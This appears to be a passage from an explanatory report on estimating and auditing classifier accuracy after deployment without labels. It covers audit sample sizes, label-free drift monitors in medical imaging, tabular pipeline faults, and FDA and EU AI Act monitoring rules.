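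These calculations count every mistake equally, which is rarely realistic. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and the classifier makes 50 mistakes, for an accuracy of 95%. If a missed illness costs $10,000 and a false alarm $200, the same accuracy can mean a total cost of $10,000, if all the mistakes are false alarms, or $500,000, if they are all missed illnesses. More specific measures are also harder to estimate than accuracy. In the classification tests of Li and colleagues, the standard methods' estimates were off by an average of 31.2 points for precision (the share of predictions of a class that are right) and 21.3 points for F1. Calibrating each class separately reduced these errors to 27.0 and 14.0 points.

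### Why a low estimate is more informative than a high one

In Rosenfeld and Garg's benchmark, ATC usually overestimated accuracy, and when it underestimated, it was off by less than 3 points on average. An ATC estimate of 70% therefore suggests that the true accuracy isn't much above 70%. If the estimate is 90%, the true accuracy could be 90%, but it could also be 60%.

How a user should act on a high estimate depends on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose a company is considering using its classifier in 100 hospitals, with the following (invented) results.

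| Estimate | Hospitals with 90% true accuracy | Hospitals with 67% true accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Above 80% | 76 | 8 |
| Below 80% | 4 | 12 |

The classifier has poor accuracy at three quarters of the hospitals with low estimates and about one in ten of those with high estimates. If each mistake costs $100, using the classifier wherever the estimate is high costs $12.19 per case on average, compared with $20 for the pathologist. If each mistake costs $180, the classifier costs $18.00 per case at the hospitals where its accuracy is good and $59.40 where it is poor. The average rises to $21.94, which is more than the pathologist costs. The classifier would be cheaper only if its accuracy were poor at less than about 5% of the hospitals the company approves, instead of 9.5%.

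A low estimate doesn't prove that the model has failed. Transport estimates can be far too low when the class proportions change, and an attacker can lower the model's confidence without causing any mistakes. But people usually respond to a low estimate by checking some labels, which does little harm if the estimate is wrong.

### What a few labels buy

If the true error rate is 5% or more, the chance that 59 random cases contain no mistakes is at most

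$$0.95^{59} = 4.85\%.$$

A hospital that labels 59 random target cases and finds no classifier mistakes can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. The test needs few labels, but a classifier with a true error rate of 2% passes it only 30% of the time. A hospital that decides in advance to allow one mistake needs 93 cases. A hospital that fails the 59-case test can't draw another 59 and claim the same confidence if they pass, because a classifier with a 5% error rate would pass at least one of three attempts 14% of the time.

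To measure accuracy rather than test it against a limit, the hospital can use Hoeffding's inequality. The accuracy measured on $n$ random cases is within $t$ of the true accuracy with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

For a margin of 10 points and 95% confidence, this gives 185 cases. Halving the margin to 5 points takes about four times as many, 738. If only overestimates matter, a one-sided version needs 150 cases for a margin of 10 points.

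In the example, the model would be right on about 124 of 185 labelled cases, or 67%. The hospital could then say with 95% confidence that the accuracy lies between 57% and 77%, below the 80% it needs. At $20 per case, the audit would cost $3,700 and prevent a loss of $130,000.

The formulas assume that the labels are correct and that the cases are independent and randomly drawn. If the 185 patches come from five patients, they share the same slides and stains, and the real uncertainty is much larger.

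A random audit is much less precise for small subgroups. A group that makes up 5% of the data gets only about nine of the 185 labels, so the margin of error for that group is 45 points. Even if the classifier gets all nine right, its error rate on the group could be as high as 28%. Drawing at random until the group has 185 labels would take about 3,700 labels. Sampling the group separately takes 370, with 185 from the group and 185 from everyone else. The hospital can then weight the two results by the groups' shares to get the overall accuracy. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that average performance can hide a decline in particular groups of patients.

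Label-free scores can help choose the groups, for example by separating inputs on which two models disagree. But the audit also needs to include confident predictions on which the models agree, since both models can make the same mistake.

### How long an audit stays valid

An audit measures accuracy on the inputs from which the hospital drew its sample. In the earlier example with groups A and B, an audit would find about 92% accuracy while group B made up 5% of patients. If group B grew to half of patients, accuracy would fall to 67.5%. A stratified audit, which measures accuracy separately for each group, would let the hospital correct for this change by reweighting the results to the new proportions. Reweighting would not correct the estimate if a new group appeared or accuracy changed within a group.

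An adversary can invalidate an audit even faster. In the ProjNorm stress test, changing each pixel by one brightness level raised the error rate from 5.6% to 96%. An audit on clean images, however large, can't rule this out. An attacker who knows when the audit takes place can also wait until it is over. Unannounced random checks of live cases help, but can easily miss rare attacks. If an attacker alters 1% of inputs, a random sample of 59 contains no altered inputs 55% of the time.

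Regular small audits are therefore often more useful than a single large one. Suppose the hospital with the tumour slides labels 20 random patches each week and investigates if it finds five or more mistakes. At the original error rate of 6.8%, it would investigate needlessly in about 1% of weeks. If the error rate rose to 29.7%, as it did at the new hospital in *WILDS*, each weekly audit would have a 75% chance of detecting the change.

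*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct declining performance, considers label-based checks better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring, because someone has to produce the labels. Label-free monitors can check for changes between audits.

### Do label-free monitors catch real failures in medicine?

In medical imaging, the evidence that monitors detect changes is clearer than the evidence that they detect harm. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three drift detectors on X-rays, including on the natural change that occurred when COVID-19 appeared. It reports that monitoring performance alone was a poor proxy for detecting drift, and that detection depended heavily on sample size and patient features. A detector may therefore correctly detect a change in the patients even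 if the classifier's measured performance has not changed.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, separated these possibilities in a controlled experiment. Their chest X-ray networks turn each image into 1,024 internal features $h$, then compute the outputs as $Wh+b$. If a change $\delta$ in the features satisfies $W\delta = 0$, then

$$W(h+\delta)+b = Wh+b,$$

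so the diagnoses stay the same. The researchers made six such changes. A monitor of the internal features raised an alarm every time, and a monitor of the outputs never did. The feature monitor was right that something had changed, but the change had no effect on the classifier's accuracy.

They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and lower contrast. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, both raised false alarms in 3% to 7% of tests. The 97% alarm rate does not show which alterations did damage. One measure of calibration improved in 22 of the 60 combinations of network and alteration.

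Badea and colleagues tested whether a monitor's signal could predict the damage by fitting a line from signal to damage on nine kinds of alteration and applying it to a tenth, on the other network. They measured damage mainly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not). The shift in the mean output probabilities predicted this damage with an average error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for a baseline that assumed the average damage seen before. For losses in AUROC and F1, however, the same signal's errors were 1.6 and 1.7 times as large as the baseline's, and a feature-based signal did best. A hospital therefore has to choose a monitor for the kind of damage it is worried about, and it needs labels from earlier shifts to estimate the amount of damage from the signal.

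The study used artificial alterations, not a live deployment. Its two main networks also missed its own quality threshold, with AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714 against a required 0.75. But two networks of other designs, which met a separate threshold of 0.70, showed the same difference between feature and output alarms.

The hospital-records test of D3M, which raised alarms when a model for younger adults was applied to older patients, comes closer to an actual failure. None of these studies shows that a label-free monitor caught a harmful drop in accuracy in a working clinic before people noticed it.

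### When patients and data pipelines change together

When a model is in use, the population it serves often changes while something in the data pipeline also breaks. In October 2026, Leest and colleagues tested their method, which reproduces changes on labelled data, on such combinations. If the age field is now missing for 60% of users, for example, they delete it from a random 60% of the old, labelled records and fill the gaps with the live system's default value. They then reweight those records to match the current population on fields that the fault didn't affect, run the model and score its predictions against the known labels.

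The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in points, when the simulated fault was missing data. The TableShift row covers the 12 publicly available datasets in the TableShift benchmark.

| Data | Old score, unchanged | Reweighting only | Both changes reproduced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TableShift | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Music subscribers | 13.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Loan defaults | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

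The ranking of the methods depends on the measure, as it did for the X-rays. For F1 on the loan data, keeping the old score gave an error of 2.9 points and reproducing both changes gave 3.4. With out-of-date activity data for the music subscribers, reweighting alone misestimated F1 by 17.0 points, compared with 11.4 for the old score and 8.5 for the combined method.

Over twelve weeks, they also tracked a model that predicts which subscribers will leave, adding five faults along the way. The size of a fault did not reliably indicate its effect. In week 6, many users' profiles failed to load, but fixing this would have helped little, and a wrong payment mapping mattered most. In week 12, replacing the out-of-date activity data would have lowered F1.

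The estimate missed the worst point in the twelve weeks, a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users leaving almost doubled. The injected faults didn't cause the fall, and Leest and colleagues could not establish what did. Labels took 37 days to arrive, so an operator relying on the estimate would not have learned of the fall until after the twelve weeks were over. The main experiments also favoured the method by assuming that the operator had identified every fault correctly. When the researchers hid some of four simultaneous faults, the errors grew with the number hidden, although reproducing even one fault still helped.

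### What regulators ask for

Regulators want evidence of performance in use, but the official documents below do not specify how to obtain it without labels. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates AI-enabled medical devices, observed in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that companies test many of these devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked what should trigger a closer assessment, how companies define a decline in performance, and how they balance automated monitoring with expert review. It was particularly interested in methods already used at scale in clinics and backed by real-world evidence, a standard that few of the estimates above could meet. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The document is explicitly not guidance, so it creates no requirements.

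Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. According to *Article 72*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies with the law. The data may come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources. The article doesn't mention labels, sample sizes or accuracy estimates. Providers whose products already have monitoring plans under other laws, such as those for medical devices, may build on those plans.

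In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. One reason, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, was that the technical standards were late. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

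Providers' obligations until then are less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the date Article 72 itself began to apply to AI in regulated products. That fits the regulation, which doesn't list the article among the postponed provisions. But the requirements that providers are supposed to check their systems against don't apply yet.

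Before the law passed, Soares (2026) warned in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the delay could leave some sensitive systems permanently outside the new rules. Under the final text, a system already on the market when the requirements start to apply comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The failures described here occur when the data change but the design stays the same, so they would not by themselves bring an older system under the Act.

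### The case for using the estimates anyway

The best argument for label-free estimates is that people often have to decide before labels exist. A bank learns of a loan default months after lending, and a card company may learn of a fraud only when a customer complains. Nguyen and colleagues point out that healthcare labels may be unavailable when a model predicts events far in the future. Treatment can also change the label, because a correct warning may lead a doctor to prevent the predicted event.

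Without an estimate, the operator usually falls back on the old validation score, which is often worse. In the example at the start of this section, that score is 92%, DoC gives 85%, and the true accuracy is 67%. The better estimate helps only if it changes the decision. If each mistake costs $100, the classifier needs 80% accuracy to be worth using, so the hospital would make the costly error of using it with either figure. If each mistake costs $180, the classifier needs 89%, so the hospital would still use it based on the old score but would correctly reject it based on DoC.

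So it makes sense to delay or stop a deployment if the estimate is low, and to require labels before deploying even if it is high. If labels will take months, the hospital can start with a small share of cases, or have a pathologist read every case alongside the classifier, which also produces labels. If neither is possible, a cautious bound such as DIS² is a better basis for the decision than an ordinary estimate, provided its assumption is plausible for the shift.

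### Questions to answer before relying on an estimate

- What decision depends on the estimate, and at what accuracy would the decision change?
- Which mistakes are the expensive ones, and does the estimate measure them or only overall accuracy?
- What does the method assume about the shift, and what reason is there to believe it here?
- How far above the true accuracy has the estimate been on its worst past shifts, using similar models and data?
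- If the classifier had learned a shortcut, would the estimate fall when the shortcut stopped working? Has anyone tried this on labelled data?
- Which subgroups might be new or growing, and how many labelled cases are there from each?
- Does anyone who can choose or alter the inputs gain from a high estimate?
- When will the first labels arrive, how many mistakes could the classifier make before then, and who has the authority to switch it off?
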